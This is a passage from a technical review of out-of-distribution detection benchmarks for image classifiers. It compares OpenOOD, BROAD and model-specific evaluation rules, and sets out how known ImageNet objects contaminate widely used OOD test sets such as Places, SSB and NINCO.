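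All of these tests use ordinary ID photographs. The full-spectrum tests add covariate-shifted images of known classes, which the detector also has to accept. For ImageNet-1K, these images come from ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs with 15 types of artificial damage at five strengths. ImageNet-R shows the classes in other styles, and ImageNet-V2 is a new sample of photographs collected slightly differently. The OOD sets stay the same, so any change in AUROC comes from the new ID images.

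For most detectors, near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 0.10. The AUROC of softmax confidence fell from 0.760 to 0.608 on near-OOD data and from 0.852 to 0.723 on far-OOD data. MOS, which sorts the classes into groups before classifying, had the smallest fall on near-OOD data, from 0.729 to 0.662. The best full-spectrum result on near-OOD data was 0.697, from a network trained with AugMix and the SHE score, which compares an image's features with a stored template for each class.

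Detectors do worse on the shifted images than these averages suggest. The ID test set has 45,000 ordinary photographs and 50,000 shifted ones, and the overall AUROC is the weighted average of the AUROCs for the two groups. If softmax confidence gets 0.760 on the ordinary group and 0.608 overall, it must get about 0.47 on the shifted group. This means that an image of a known object in an unfamiliar style or with artificial damage gets a higher confidence score than an image of an unknown class slightly less than half the time. The same calculation gives about 0.60 for MOS.

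Zhang and colleagues want detectors to accept shifted images, partly because people still recognise a blurry dog. Their other reason is practical. A system that abstains whenever its detector flags an image would discard correct answers on shifted images, undoing the work of researchers who make classifiers more robust.

This reason depends on the classifier's answers being correct. The classifier labelled 76.2% of the ordinary photographs correctly but only 54.4% of the ordinary and shifted images together, which implies that it labelled roughly 35% of the shifted images correctly. A detector with a perfect full-spectrum score would accept all the shifted images, and about two in three of them would have the wrong label.

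### Five kinds of shift

Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, take the opposite view of shifted images. They argue that it may be easier to raise a flag than to give the right answer, and that many detectors only find the kind of unexpected input their designers expected. Their benchmark, BROAD, uses ImageNet-1K as the ID data and twelve OOD datasets in five groups:

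- Novel classes come from iNaturalist, OpenImage-O and ImageNet-O.
- Adversarial attacks are ImageNet pictures with small changes, computed to make a classifier fail. Two attack methods target a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and a vision transformer (ViT).
- Synthetic images show ImageNet classes as drawn by two image generators, BigGAN and Stable Diffusion, with 25 images per class from each.
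- Corruptions are four types from ImageNet-C (blur, noise, snow and brightness), all at full strength.
- Images with several classes are 2,000 photographs from the COCO collection, each with at least two ImageNet classes taking up much of the picture.

The last group was new. The motivating example is a scanner for dangerous objects that labels an image of a knife next to a hat as "hat" and lets the bag through. Because COCO photographs might differ from ImageNet in other ways, Guille-Escuret and colleagues also built a control set of COCO images with only one of the classes. Most detectors performed close to chance on the control set, so in the main set they are mostly detecting the second object.

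The table gives AUROC with the transformer as the classifier. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far an image's features differ from the usual pattern, and DICE leaves out the less important weights in the last layer.

| Detector | Novel classes | Attacks | Synthetic | Corruptions | Several classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.906 | 0.585 | 0.648 | 0.786 | 0.719 |
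| ViM | 0.958 | 0.569 | 0.610 | 0.798 | 0.685 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.974 | 0.748 | 0.690 | 0.833 | 0.634 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.892 | 0.856 | 0.725 | 0.956 | 0.261 |
| DICE | 0.557 | 0.783 | 0.778 | 0.867 | 0.612 |
| Ensemble of eight scores | 0.950 | 0.827 | 0.785 | 0.928 | 0.733 |

A developer who tested only on novel classes would choose the last-layer Mahalanobis score and miss that it is mediocre on three of the other groups. The all-layer version is the best single score on attacks and corruptions, but it rates pictures with two objects as more typical than ordinary ImageNet photographs. The ranking also changes with the classifier. The last-layer score has the best average of any single score on the transformer but the third worst on the ResNet.

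Some of the failures occur because an attack that pushes the network towards a wrong answer can also make it very confident in that answer. With softmax confidence and the energy score, high confidence counts as a sign that an input is in-distribution. One attack on the ResNet reduced their AUROCs to 0.31 and 0.19 respectively.

The ensemble models the joint distribution of several existing scores on correctly classified ID images, and flags unusual combinations. It raised the average over the five groups from 0.776, for the best single score, to 0.844 on the transformer. On the ResNet the gain was smaller, from 0.719 to 0.739. (The paper puts it at 0.040, but that is the margin over ReAct, and its own results show SHE ahead of ReAct.)

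### A dog in artificial snow

OpenOOD and BROAD both draw on ImageNet-C, so the same image can appear in both. For example, a photograph of a dog with heavy snow added by a program shows a known class in an unusual style. A detector that flags this image is wrong in OpenOOD's full-spectrum test but correct in BROAD.

AUROC hides this conflict. BROAD compares snowy dogs with ordinary photographs, and the full-spectrum test compares both with unknown classes. A detector that scores ordinary dogs 0.9, snowy dogs 0.5 and unknown animals 0.2 would get a perfect AUROC on both tests. Using the detector requires a threshold, which must fall either above 0.5, rejecting the snowy dogs, or below it, accepting them.

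Real detectors don't order data so neatly, and for them the two goals do conflict. Mondal and colleagues, who take the same position as BROAD on this, tested how well detectors flag ImageNet-R as OOD. Their results can be compared with the full-spectrum results of Zhang and colleagues, as both are for a ResNet-50. GradNorm is a score based on the gradients of the last layer's weights.

| Detector | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | ImageNet-R counted as OOD |
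|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.760 | 0.608 | 0.805 |
| SHE | 0.738 | 0.612 | 0.761 |
| GradNorm | 0.730 | 0.627 | 0.697 |

On the full-spectrum test, the three detectors rank in the reverse of their order on the standard test. The better a detector is at flagging unusual styles, the more its performance drops when it has to accept them. Three detectors are a small sample, but this pattern is expected because ImageNet-R makes up 30,000 of the 50,000 shifted images.

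The two benchmarks make different assumptions about support. OpenOOD requires the ID and OOD *labels* to be disjoint but doesn't specify whether the inputs overlap. The full-spectrum setting also treats every image of a known class as ID, however it looks. This contradicts the benchmark's formal definition. If no training photograph looks like a dog in heavy artificial snow, pairs of such an image and the label "dog" form a region with zero ID probability, so they are OOD by that definition. Zhang and colleagues call them ID because "dog" is a known class. One repair is to remove the input from the definition. Another is to declare that the ID distribution includes snow, but then it is no longer the distribution that produced the training data.

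BROAD mostly counts images as OOD when they fall outside the support of the ID distribution in *input* space. Snow, blur and adversarial attacks give images that ordinary photography would hardly ever produce. Two of its groups don't fit this definition. Images with several objects are included because no single label is right for them, which is a criterion based on labels rather than inputs. The other group comes from BigGAN, which was trained on ImageNet, so the better it works, the more its images overlap with the ID distribution. No detector could distinguish a perfect generator's images from real ones, so the best possible AUROC would be 0.5. Guille-Escuret and colleagues accept that synthetic images may one day become indistinguishable from real ones.

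### Rejecting whatever the model gets wrong

In 2023, Averly and Chao proposed a third, "model-specific" answer, under which a detector should reject the inputs that the deployed model gets wrong and accept those it gets right, whatever the cause. Whether to flag the snowy dog then depends on the classifier. With snow at full strength, the ResNet-50 in BROAD labelled 15.6% of images correctly and the transformer 56.8%, so a detector should flag most of these images for the ResNet-50 and fewer than half for the transformer.

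| Image given to an ImageNet classifier | OpenOOD, full-spectrum | BROAD | Model-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown class | flag | flag | flag |
| Dog in artificial snow, labelled "dog" | accept | flag | accept |
| Dog in artificial snow, labelled "wolf" | accept | flag | flag |
| Ordinary photograph of a dog, labelled "wolf" | accept | accept | flag |

This rule is appealing because users mostly care about wrong answers, and it needs no claim about supports, which nobody can check. It also reveals odd requirements in the other two benchmarks. The ResNet labelled 88.6% of BigGAN's images correctly, compared with 74.2% of real ImageNet photographs, yet BROAD requires a detector to flag the BigGAN images. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.41 on them, which BROAD counts as a failure but which is sensible if confidence is meant to predict correct answers.

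Guille-Escuret and colleagues come close to the model-specific view in a second set of tests, on "error detection", which compare shifted images that the classifier got wrong with ordinary images that it got right. On brightened photographs, the AUROC of softmax confidence with the ResNet rose from 0.70 in the first set of tests to 0.93 in the second. The classifier had labelled 56% of the brightened images correctly, so many of the detector's apparent misses were images that it was reasonable to accept.

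They conclude from such results that detecting shifts and detecting errors go together. But these tests leave out shifted images with correct labels, the group on which the definitions disagree. A detector that reacted only to snow would do very well. The all-layer Mahalanobis score may behave similarly. On the transformer, it had an AUROC of 0.99 for errors on corrupted images but only 0.55 for errors on ordinary photographs, where softmax confidence reached 0.89.

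A drawback of the model-specific rule is that the images a detector should reject depend on the classifier, so AUROCs from teams using different classifiers are not comparable. A better classifier may even make its detector look worse, because the mistakes that are easiest to detect disappear first. Zhang and colleagues make a related complaint about a benchmark by Galil and colleagues, which picks OOD images separately for each combination of classifier and detector.

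The rule also counts a lucky guess as a success. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, argue for ignoring the classifier altogether. A measured error rate predicts future errors only if future inputs come from the same distribution. Outside that distribution, a correct label on one snowy dog doesn't guarantee a correct label on the next, so they would check whether an input belongs to the training distribution before looking at the prediction. Some users also want a flag even when the label is right. A security team would like to know about a failed attack, and a newspaper would like to know that a photograph is synthetic.

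Joint scoring is a compromise that keeps the usual OOD datasets. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, count an acceptance as correct only if the input is ID and its label is right. They give each input two scores, one for being ID and one for having the right label, and accept it only if both pass their thresholds. Precision is then the share of accepted inputs that are ID with a correct label, and recall is the number of such inputs divided by the number of all ID inputs. The F1 score combines the two:

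F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the chatbot in the ten-message example mislabels "Do I need a coat?". With a single score and a threshold of 0.70, it accepts four weather questions and the roast chicken message. Three of these five acceptances are correct, so precision and recall are both 3/5 and F1 is 0.60. Raising the threshold to 0.91 excludes the coat question and the roast chicken message, which raises F1 to 0.75.

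The joint measure can rank two networks when separate tests favour different ones. Li and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-100, one in the standard way and one with CutMix, which combines parts of different training images. The CutMix network was better at detecting MNIST digits, but the standard network was better at detecting its own errors and scored higher on the joint measure. Across the OpenOOD datasets, adding a separate OOD score helped clearly on far-OOD data but hardly at all on near-OOD data.

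When one picks the thresholds on the test data, the best F1 with two scores can never be lower than the best F1 with either score alone, because the search over pairs of thresholds includes pairs that disable one score. The optimal rule, which Franc and colleagues derived, limits the sum of the two risks rather than each one separately. With a limit of 0.3, that rule rejects an input that contributes 0.25 to each risk, though two separate limits of 0.3 would accept it.

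### Keeping the tuning data out of the test

Whatever counts as OOD, a test is misleading if the developer has tuned the detector on the same kind of OOD data. To measure how misleading, Shafaei and colleagues used three datasets at a time. They trained each method to separate the first, the ID data, from the second, then tested it with a third, unseen dataset in place of the second. They ran 308 of these triplets for each method, drawn from seven image datasets and two kinds of noise. The tests used equal numbers of ID and OOD images, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

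A plain binary classifier separated the first dataset from the second almost perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 68% on the third. In general, the more freely a method could adapt to the second dataset, the more a two-dataset test overstated its performance. ODIN, which rescales the softmax and slightly alters each image before scoring it, did best overall but still averaged below 80%. The problem still existed in 2026, since Lee and Kang's detectors had learned to recognise particular datasets.

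OpenOOD v1.5 meets this standard for most but not all of its test sets. For CIFAR, the tuning images and one of the six test sets both come from Tiny ImageNet. Their classes differ, but their processing is the same. For ImageNet, the tuning images and one of the five test sets both come from OpenImage-O.

Results with outlier exposure suggest that such a family resemblance can matter. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues trained with OOD images from 597 ImageNet classes, none of which occur in the test sets. Near-OOD AUROC was 0.883, against 0.811 for the best method without OOD images. On far-OOD data it was 0.814, well below the 0.884 of a method that had seen no OOD images at all. They put the near-OOD result down to the similarity between the training images and Tiny ImageNet. (On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure did well on both groups.)

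BROAD comes closer to the standard because it uses no OOD tuning. Guille-Escuret and colleagues chose their ensemble's settings by how well it found errors on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The exception is ODIN, which uses default settings that other researchers had tuned on novel classes.

Individual papers are less consistent. Mondal and colleagues tuned PLF's seven parameters under the OpenOOD rules and kept the same values for their tests on covariate shift, which is a fair test of whether the settings carry over. In other experiments in the same paper, they tuned on part of the iSUN dataset and then included iSUN among the test sets, a practice that goes back to ODIN.

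A fixed public benchmark also allows a slower kind of tuning that no rule about validation images can prevent. Researchers test each new idea on the same five or six OOD datasets and publish the ones that do well.

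## Known objects hidden in ImageNet's OOD test sets

Several of these datasets are also flawed because many of their "OOD" photographs contain objects from ImageNet classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked twelve test sets that researchers pair with ImageNet-1K. They call an image OOD only if it contains no object from any of the 1,000 classes, not even in the background.

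About 400 random images from each set were checked by eye for known objects. The check excluded ambiguous images, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample. Several of the sets come from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that also supplied ImageNet-1K's classes.

| Test set | Content | Share with a known object |
|---|---|---|
| Places | scenes | 59.5% |
| Species | plants, animals and fungi | 57.0% |
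| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K classes, distant from ImageNet-1K | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K classes, close to ImageNet-1K | 41.6% |
| COOD | ImageNet-21K classes | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | ImageNet-21K classes | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSetClasses | classes from an older ImageNet list | 26.9% |
| Textures | 47 kinds of pattern | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K images that mislead a classifier | 20.2% |
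| Textures43 | Textures without four overlapping patterns | 20.0% |
| OpenImage-O | varied photographs | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

With 400 images per set, sampling error is at most about five percentage points either way. The true shares may be higher, because known objects are easy to overlook. In a later project, annotators marked 474 of ImageNet-1K's own validation images as showing no ImageNet-1K class. Rozumnyi and colleagues examined those images more closely and found a known class in 197. The 474 images were unusually difficult, so the error rate on ordinary ones is probably lower.

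The ID test set has errors too. Rozumnyi and colleagues built their own benchmark from 655 ImageNet validation images (1.3% of the set) that show something outside the 1,000 classes. In an ordinary test, a detector that correctly rejects one of these images is marked wrong.

### Why new labels do not guarantee new images

Most of these sets started from a list of labels with the ImageNet-1K classes removed. OpenOOD's rule about overlapping classes also starts from labels. But a detector receives only the image, and two lists with no label in common can still describe the same images.

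Known objects end up in OOD test sets partly because a photograph usually has a single label but can show many things. A picture labelled "sky" may include a plane, one labelled "table knife" may include a plate, and a texture image labelled "striped" may show a zebra. Plane, plate and zebra are all ImageNet-1K classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues call this incidental contamination.

Categories can also be nested. "Hayfield" in Places overlaps with "hay" in ImageNet-1K, and the rainbow lorikeets in the SSB sets belong to the known class "lorikeet". Bitterwolf and colleagues call this categorical contamination. The pickup trucks in CIFAR-100 cause the same problem for CIFAR-10. Comparing class names won't find such cases. Comparing positions in WordNet, the tree of concepts from which ImageNet takes its labels, finds only some of them. For example, "police dog" is neither above nor below any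 other dog class in WordNet, although most of its pictures show German shepherds.

Other labels are ambiguous even to people. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) gives the example of violins and violas, which are hard to tell apart unless they are side by side. Nearly every picture labelled "aqualung" shows a scuba diver wearing one, and "scuba diver" is an ImageNet-1K class. The same photograph could have ended up in either the in-distribution or the OOD set, so the labelling itself created an overlapping mixture.

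Labeling a hayfield as OOD is an error on almost any definition, but images with incidental ID objects are more debatable. One of the audited images shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet-1K class, with oranges in the background. A classifier that outputs "orange" has correctly identified part of the picture but missed the animal. Bitterwolf and colleagues count the image as ID, while someone running a wildlife survey would probably want it flagged. Their percentages include both kinds of contamination, so counting only main objects would give lower figures.

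### The best possible score on a contaminated set

Suppose a share m of the "OOD" test images really come from the ID distribution. Suppose also that a detector is perfect on the rest, giving every truly OOD image a lower score than every ID image, and that no two scores are equal. A random ID test image then always outscores a truly OOD image, but it outscores a mislabelled one only half the time:

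AUROC = (1 − m) · 1 + m · 0.5 = 1 − m/2

The threshold that accepts 95% of the ID test images also accepts 95% of the mislabelled ones, and none of the others:

FPR95 = 0.95 · m

If m is 30%, the perfect detector gets an AUROC of 0.85 and an FPR95 of 28.5%.

If an imperfect detector has an AUROC of A on the truly OOD images, its measured AUROC is (1 − m)A + m/2. With m = 0.3, two detectors with true AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.80 would get 0.78 and 0.71. This kind of contamination makes good detectors look worse and narrows the gaps between them, but it doesn't change their order.

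The mislabelled images usually aren't a random sample of ImageNet photographs, and this can change the order of the detectors. The known object may be small, half hidden or in an unusual setting, so a detector can reject these images and still accept ordinary ID ones. Suppose a mediocre detector has an AUROC of 0.90 on the truly OOD images and 0.95 on the mislabelled ones, because it fails to recognise the objects in them. Its overall AUROC is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.915. A detector that makes no mistakes on the truly OOD images, but recognises the known objects in the mislabelled ones as easily as any others, has an AUROC of only 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

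For example, Bitterwolf and colleagues gave the picture of the flying fox to a vision transformer and to a ResNet-50, a weaker network, using softmax confidence as the score. Both networks accept 95% of ID images at a confidence threshold of 38%. The transformer recognised the oranges with a confidence above the threshold, which counted as a false positive, while the ResNet's guess of "squirrel monkey" fell below it and counted as a correct rejection.

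Published scores suggest that detectors commonly reject known objects in these test sets. Known objects appear in 59.5% of the Places images. A detector that accepted 95% of those images, as it does ordinary ImageNet photographs, would have an FPR95 of at least 56.5% on Places. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 detection scores on EVA02-L, a recent classifier, and the best had an FPR95 of 25.3% on Places, so it must have rejected more than half of the images with known objects. Choosing the score with the lowest FPR95 on such a set favours scores that reject the most known objects.

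A leak in the data used to fit a detector can do more damage. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) studies detectors fitted to ID data that still include the training images of a class later used as "OOD". The detector then learns that this class is normal, which can push its AUROC below 0.5. Known objects in the test set can't push a perfect detector's AUROC below 0.5, and it falls to 0.5 only if every "OOD" image is mislabelled.

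### Scores before and after cleaning

Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the images with known objects from their samples and retested the same detectors. The table gives FPR95 for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

| Test set | Detection score | All sampled images | Cleaned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | Softmax confidence | 59.5% | 39.9% |
| Places | Mahalanobis | 58.3% | 32.0% |
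| Species | Softmax confidence | 66.2% | 40.7% |
| Species | Mahalanobis | 49.5% | 16.3% |

The Mahalanobis score had hardly any advantage over softmax confidence on the full Places sample, but it led by eight points on the cleaned sample. On Species, cleaning increased its lead from 17 points to 24.

Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that contamination penalises better detectors because they recognise more of the known objects. Their figures support this for Places, where the Mahalanobis score accepted about 74% of the images they later removed, compared with 71% for softmax confidence. On Species, the Mahalanobis score accepted fewer of the removed images than softmax confidence did, about 75% compared with 86%. Roughly six points of its 17-point lead on Species came from rejecting more images of known objects. Its lead still grew after cleaning because it was larger on the truly OOD images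 than on the removed ones.

Cleaning changed the gaps between methods more than their ranking. On Places, the energy score replaced ViM as the best of eleven methods for this transformer, but the two differed by one image in the cleaned sample.

### NINCO, a set checked image by image

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) to replace the contaminated sets. They took 35 of its 64 classes from Species, seven from a food dataset and the rest from other collections and websites, for a total of 5,879 images. They used WordNet's definitions, biological classifications and Wikipedia to decide whether each candidate class overlapped with a known one. They excluded a class if it matched any keyword for an ImageNet-1K class. For example, they excluded Sumatran orangutans because "orangutan" is a keyword for an ImageNet-1K class, even though that class also lists the scientific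 name of the Bornean species.

They then checked every image themselves instead of hiring annotators. Nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, so each image was shown beside a classifier's top five predictions. They deleted an image if a known object was even partly visible, if they were unsure, or if the supposed OOD object was missing, as in photographs of animal tracks.

Rankings on NINCO differed from those on the older sets. For a version of the transformer that takes higher-resolution images, ViM was the best method on the older sets, but the Mahalanobis score was best on NINCO. The relative Mahalanobis score (RMDS in OpenOOD) rose from sixth place to second. Cleaning probably explains part of the difference, because on the cleaned samples of the older sets, ViM and the Mahalanobis score tied with an average FPR95 of 22.4%, and the relative version came third.

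With softmax confidence as the score, transformers pretrained with CLIP were the best networks on the older sets, but a convolutional network, ConvNeXt-B, beat them on NINCO. A CLIP-pretrained transformer still beat ConvNeXt-B on the cleaned older samples, with an FPR95 of 37.3% against 38.6%, so the reversal must come mainly from NINCO's choice of classes rather than from the removal of known objects.

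That choice matters because results vary widely between classes. The best combination of network and score had a mean FPR95 of 27.5%, but it accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which classifiers often confuse with sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which they confuse with bagels. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the result for every class. They also supply 17 sets of simple artificial images that any detector should reject, but some otherwise strong methods fail on these. With ConvNeXt-B, both ViM and the Mahalanobis score accepted every plain black, white or grey image, which a broken or covered camera might produce.

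### New classes in a familiar style

NINCO takes nearly all its images from outside ImageNet, so a detector might still recognise the source instead of the new class. To avoid this, two other benchmarks draw their OOD images from ImageNet-21K, which was collected and labelled in the same way as ImageNet-1K.

The older one is the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB), which Vaze, Han and colleagues introduced in *Open-Set Recognition* (2021). Open-set recognition means classifying known classes while rejecting new ones. For each ImageNet-21K class outside ImageNet-1K, Vaze and colleagues added up its distances in the WordNet tree to all 1,000 known classes. The 1,000 classes with the largest totals became SSB-easy, and the 1,000 with the smallest became SSB-hard. The benchmark also has separate tests on birds, cars and aircraft, each with classes that are all variants of one thing. For birds, difficulty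 depends on how many of 312 labelled attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, a new species shares with a known one.

Vaze and colleagues found that a classifier's accuracy on known classes largely predicts how well it rejects new classes. On earlier, smaller benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95. They therefore trained the softmax baseline for longer and with better data augmentation, and its AUROC on TinyImageNet rose from 0.577 to 0.827, above the 0.782 reported for a leading specialised method. On the new benchmark, they compared ARPL, a specialised training method, with an ordinary classifier that used its largest logit as the detection score.

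| SSB test, easy / hard | Largest logit | ARPL |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.883 / 0.793 | 0.835 / 0.755 |
| Aircraft | 0.907 / 0.823 | 0.870 / 0.777 |
| ImageNet | 0.787 / 0.728 | 0.793 / 0.740 |

The simple method did better on birds and aircraft, and slightly worse on ImageNet. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, by two of the same researchers and a colleague, later found that the largest logit also performed well in large-scale tests, but outlier exposure, the best method on small benchmarks, did not. The paper attributes much of outlier exposure's earlier success to stand-in images that resembled the OOD test images.

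The contamination that Bitterwolf and colleagues found makes the ImageNet results hard to interpret. If 53.4% of SSB-easy images were ordinary ID images, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 0.733. Both methods exceeded that, so they must have ranked many images with known objects below typical ImageNet photographs. Distance in the tree evidently didn't keep known objects out, since the "easy" set contained more of them than the "hard" one.

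Yang and colleagues (a different group from the one that wrote the OOD survey) tried to fix this with ImageNet-OOD. They started from ImageNet-21K and removed every ImageNet-1K class, along with everything above or below it in WordNet. They also removed all living things, because WordNet's hierarchy is unreliable there and doesn't, for example, place "herbivore" above "cattle". They then excluded classes that a classifier might reasonably treat as variants of known ones. For example, a classifier trained to tell dogs from vehicles may have learned to tell animals from vehicles, so it could reasonably group a cat with the dogs even though cats are a new class.

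After that, they spent 20 hours choosing 637 visually distinct classes and six hours reviewing the images, of which 31,807 remain. One person reviewing them in six hours would have about 0.7 seconds per image. That may be enough to notice a wrong label but is hardly enough to find a small plate in the background, so NINCO's image-by-image check is probably stricter.

They tested nine detection scores on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The first two columns of results use ordinary ImageNet photographs as ID data. The third uses ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons and other renditions of known classes. A good detector of new classes should therefore accept its images.

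| Detection score | OpenImage-O as OOD | ImageNet-OOD as OOD | ImageNet-R as ID, ImageNet-OOD as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.480 |
| Largest logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.404 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.389 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.359 |
| ASH | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.462 |

ASH beat softmax confidence by 0.055 on OpenImage-O, but no method beat softmax confidence by more than 0.009 on ImageNet-OOD. All five scores in the table usually ranked a photograph of an unknown object above a drawing of a known one, and the newer scores did so more often than softmax confidence did.

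Yang and colleagues conclude that newer detectors respond more to style than to new classes. The first two columns alone don't prove this, because the two OOD sets also differ in content, but other tests support it. In one, they zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, which the classifier still labelled correctly with 98% confidence. ViM ranked the photograph above 99% of ImageNet-OOD images before the zoom, but above only 62% afterwards. They also ran detectors on networks with random weights, which have no training data and so give no basis for rating one image as more familiar than another. AUROC was about 0.5 on ImageNet-OOD, as expected, but the detectors still rated heavily blurred images as OOD and noisy ones as ID.

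The largest logit does slightly better than softmax confidence on ImageNet-OOD, but this is because it gives higher ranks to ImageNet photographs that the classifier had mislabelled. The two methods rank the unknown objects about equally low. When Yang and colleagues counted the mislabelled photographs as ones to reject, the largest logit's AUROC was 0.841, compared with 0.869 for softmax confidence.

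Newer scores can still help with some networks. On NINCO, the Mahalanobis score cut the mean FPR95 of a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K from 51.9% to 27.5%, but raised that of a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K from 72.4% to 85.9%.

### Contaminated sets in 2025 and 2026

These datasets have stayed in use since the audit. Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues write in *ClusterMine* (2025) that a group of four ImageNet test sets, including Places, "remains widely adopted to date", and cite the audit's figure of almost 60% for Places. They left Places out of their own tests and chose six sets that they considered to have little overlap with ImageNet. These included ImageNet-O and Textures43, though the audit had found known objects in about 20% of the images in each.

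With that much contamination, a detector that scored known objects like ordinary ID images could reach an AUROC of at most about 0.90. Adaloglou and colleagues measured 0.936 for their method on ImageNet-O and 0.935 on Textures43, so part of that performance probably comes from rejecting images that contain known objects.

*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls ImageNet-O "a valuable benchmark" and describes it alongside NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, but *ICONIC-444* (2026) cites both kinds of contamination as a reason for building a new dataset. Rozumnyi and colleagues report results on the full versions of eleven of the older sets, but warn that scoring on these counts correct acceptances as errors. They also report results on the 2,715 images that remained after Bitterwolf and colleagues cleaned their samples. With EVA02-L, the lowest FPR95 was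 12.2% on this cleaned collection, 16.9% on NINCO, 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD and 33.1% on the full SSB-hard set.

SSB-hard is also one of the two near-OOD sets for ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5, the benchmark Mondal and colleagues used in 2026. The other is NINCO. If OpenOOD's copy of SSB-hard is as contaminated as the audited sample, and the known objects look like ordinary ID images, a perfect detector would score 0.79 on SSB-hard and 1 on NINCO, averaging about 0.90. The best average Mondal and colleagues reported was 0.782, so detectors may have less room to improve than a maximum of 1 would suggest.

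## Whether a classifier's uncertainty can reveal OOD inputs

Cleaning a test set makes its scores more accurate, but it doesn't explain why detectors miss images that really are OOD. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025; not the Li group that proposed joint scoring) attribute these misses to the underlying classifier. Training teaches a classifier to distinguish the ID classes from each other but doesn't require it to distinguish ID inputs from other inputs. A detector that uses the classifier's outputs or features therefore measures something that is, at best, related to being OOD.

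### Uncertain labels and distant features

Scores computed from the logits, such as softmax confidence and energy, measure how unsure the classifier is about which ID class to choose. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell CIFAR-10's automobiles from its trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The network confidently labelled dogs as trucks, and its confidence on dogs had almost the same distribution as its confidence on real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the two.

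ID inputs can also have uncertain labels. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier should be unsure which label to give them. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as ID data and ImageNet-OOD as OOD data, AUROC was around 0.6.

Other scores, such as the Mahalanobis score, measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Fur alone is enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, so training did not require the network to learn how cats differ from dogs.

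*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves a version of this for training data from a single domain, such as X-rays. If every training image is an X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help to identify the disease. The proof shows that a network discards this information if it compresses its input as far as it can without losing information about the label. A detector would need the discarded information to reject a holiday photograph. Real networks compress less thoroughly, which is probably one reason feature distances work at all.

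Changing how the classifier is trained can help. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) trains a classifier with guidance from a second network, the teacher. On average across eight single-domain datasets, this lowered the FPR95 of a ResNet-50's Mahalanobis score on images from other domains from 25.6% to 13.9%. New classes within the same domain are much harder to detect. With the teacher's own features, FPR95 was 1.1% on images from other domains and 81.2% on new classes from the same domain.

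### How often it happens on ImageNet

Li and colleagues tested how common these failures are in 14 larger networks, with ImageNet as the ID data and ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist as OOD data. Softmax confidence had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and three other scores computed from the logits also averaged over 60%. These scores did about as well as guessing on the "striped" class of Textures, but that result is hard to interpret because some of the striped images may show zebras, a known class.

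An experiment with text has a similar problem. The language model BART had learned from a dataset called Multi-NLI to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID sentence pairs, it also accepted at least 95% of pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions. But SNLI has the same three labels as BART's training data, so BART may have been right to be confident, and a full-spectrum test would count these pairs as ID. On QNLI, a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia, FPR95 was between 83% and 88%. (The paper's main text puts it above 92%, which its detailed results contradict.)

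Li and colleagues tested whether the features lack the information needed to separate ID from OOD images or the Mahalanobis score fails to use it. They first trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both ID and OOD images. It could not separate the two perfectly on the harder datasets. They call the remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method, but that claim is too strong, because a curved boundary might separate features that a linear one cannot.

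They then found the directions in feature space along which the ID and OOD images, taken together, vary most. Restricting the Mahalanobis score to the best-performing number of these directions raised its AUROC by more than 0.10 on average, so the features contained useful information that the full score obscured. But choosing which directions to keep requires OOD data, and the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

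*Decodable but Not Detectable* found the same kind of gap in 19 settings without leaked classes. A linear classifier fitted with OOD labels had an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector fitted to ID data alone closed the gap. In one setting, the OOD data were newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, a topic held out of training. The classifier with OOD labels reached 0.88, but the detectors reached only 0.51 to 0.60.

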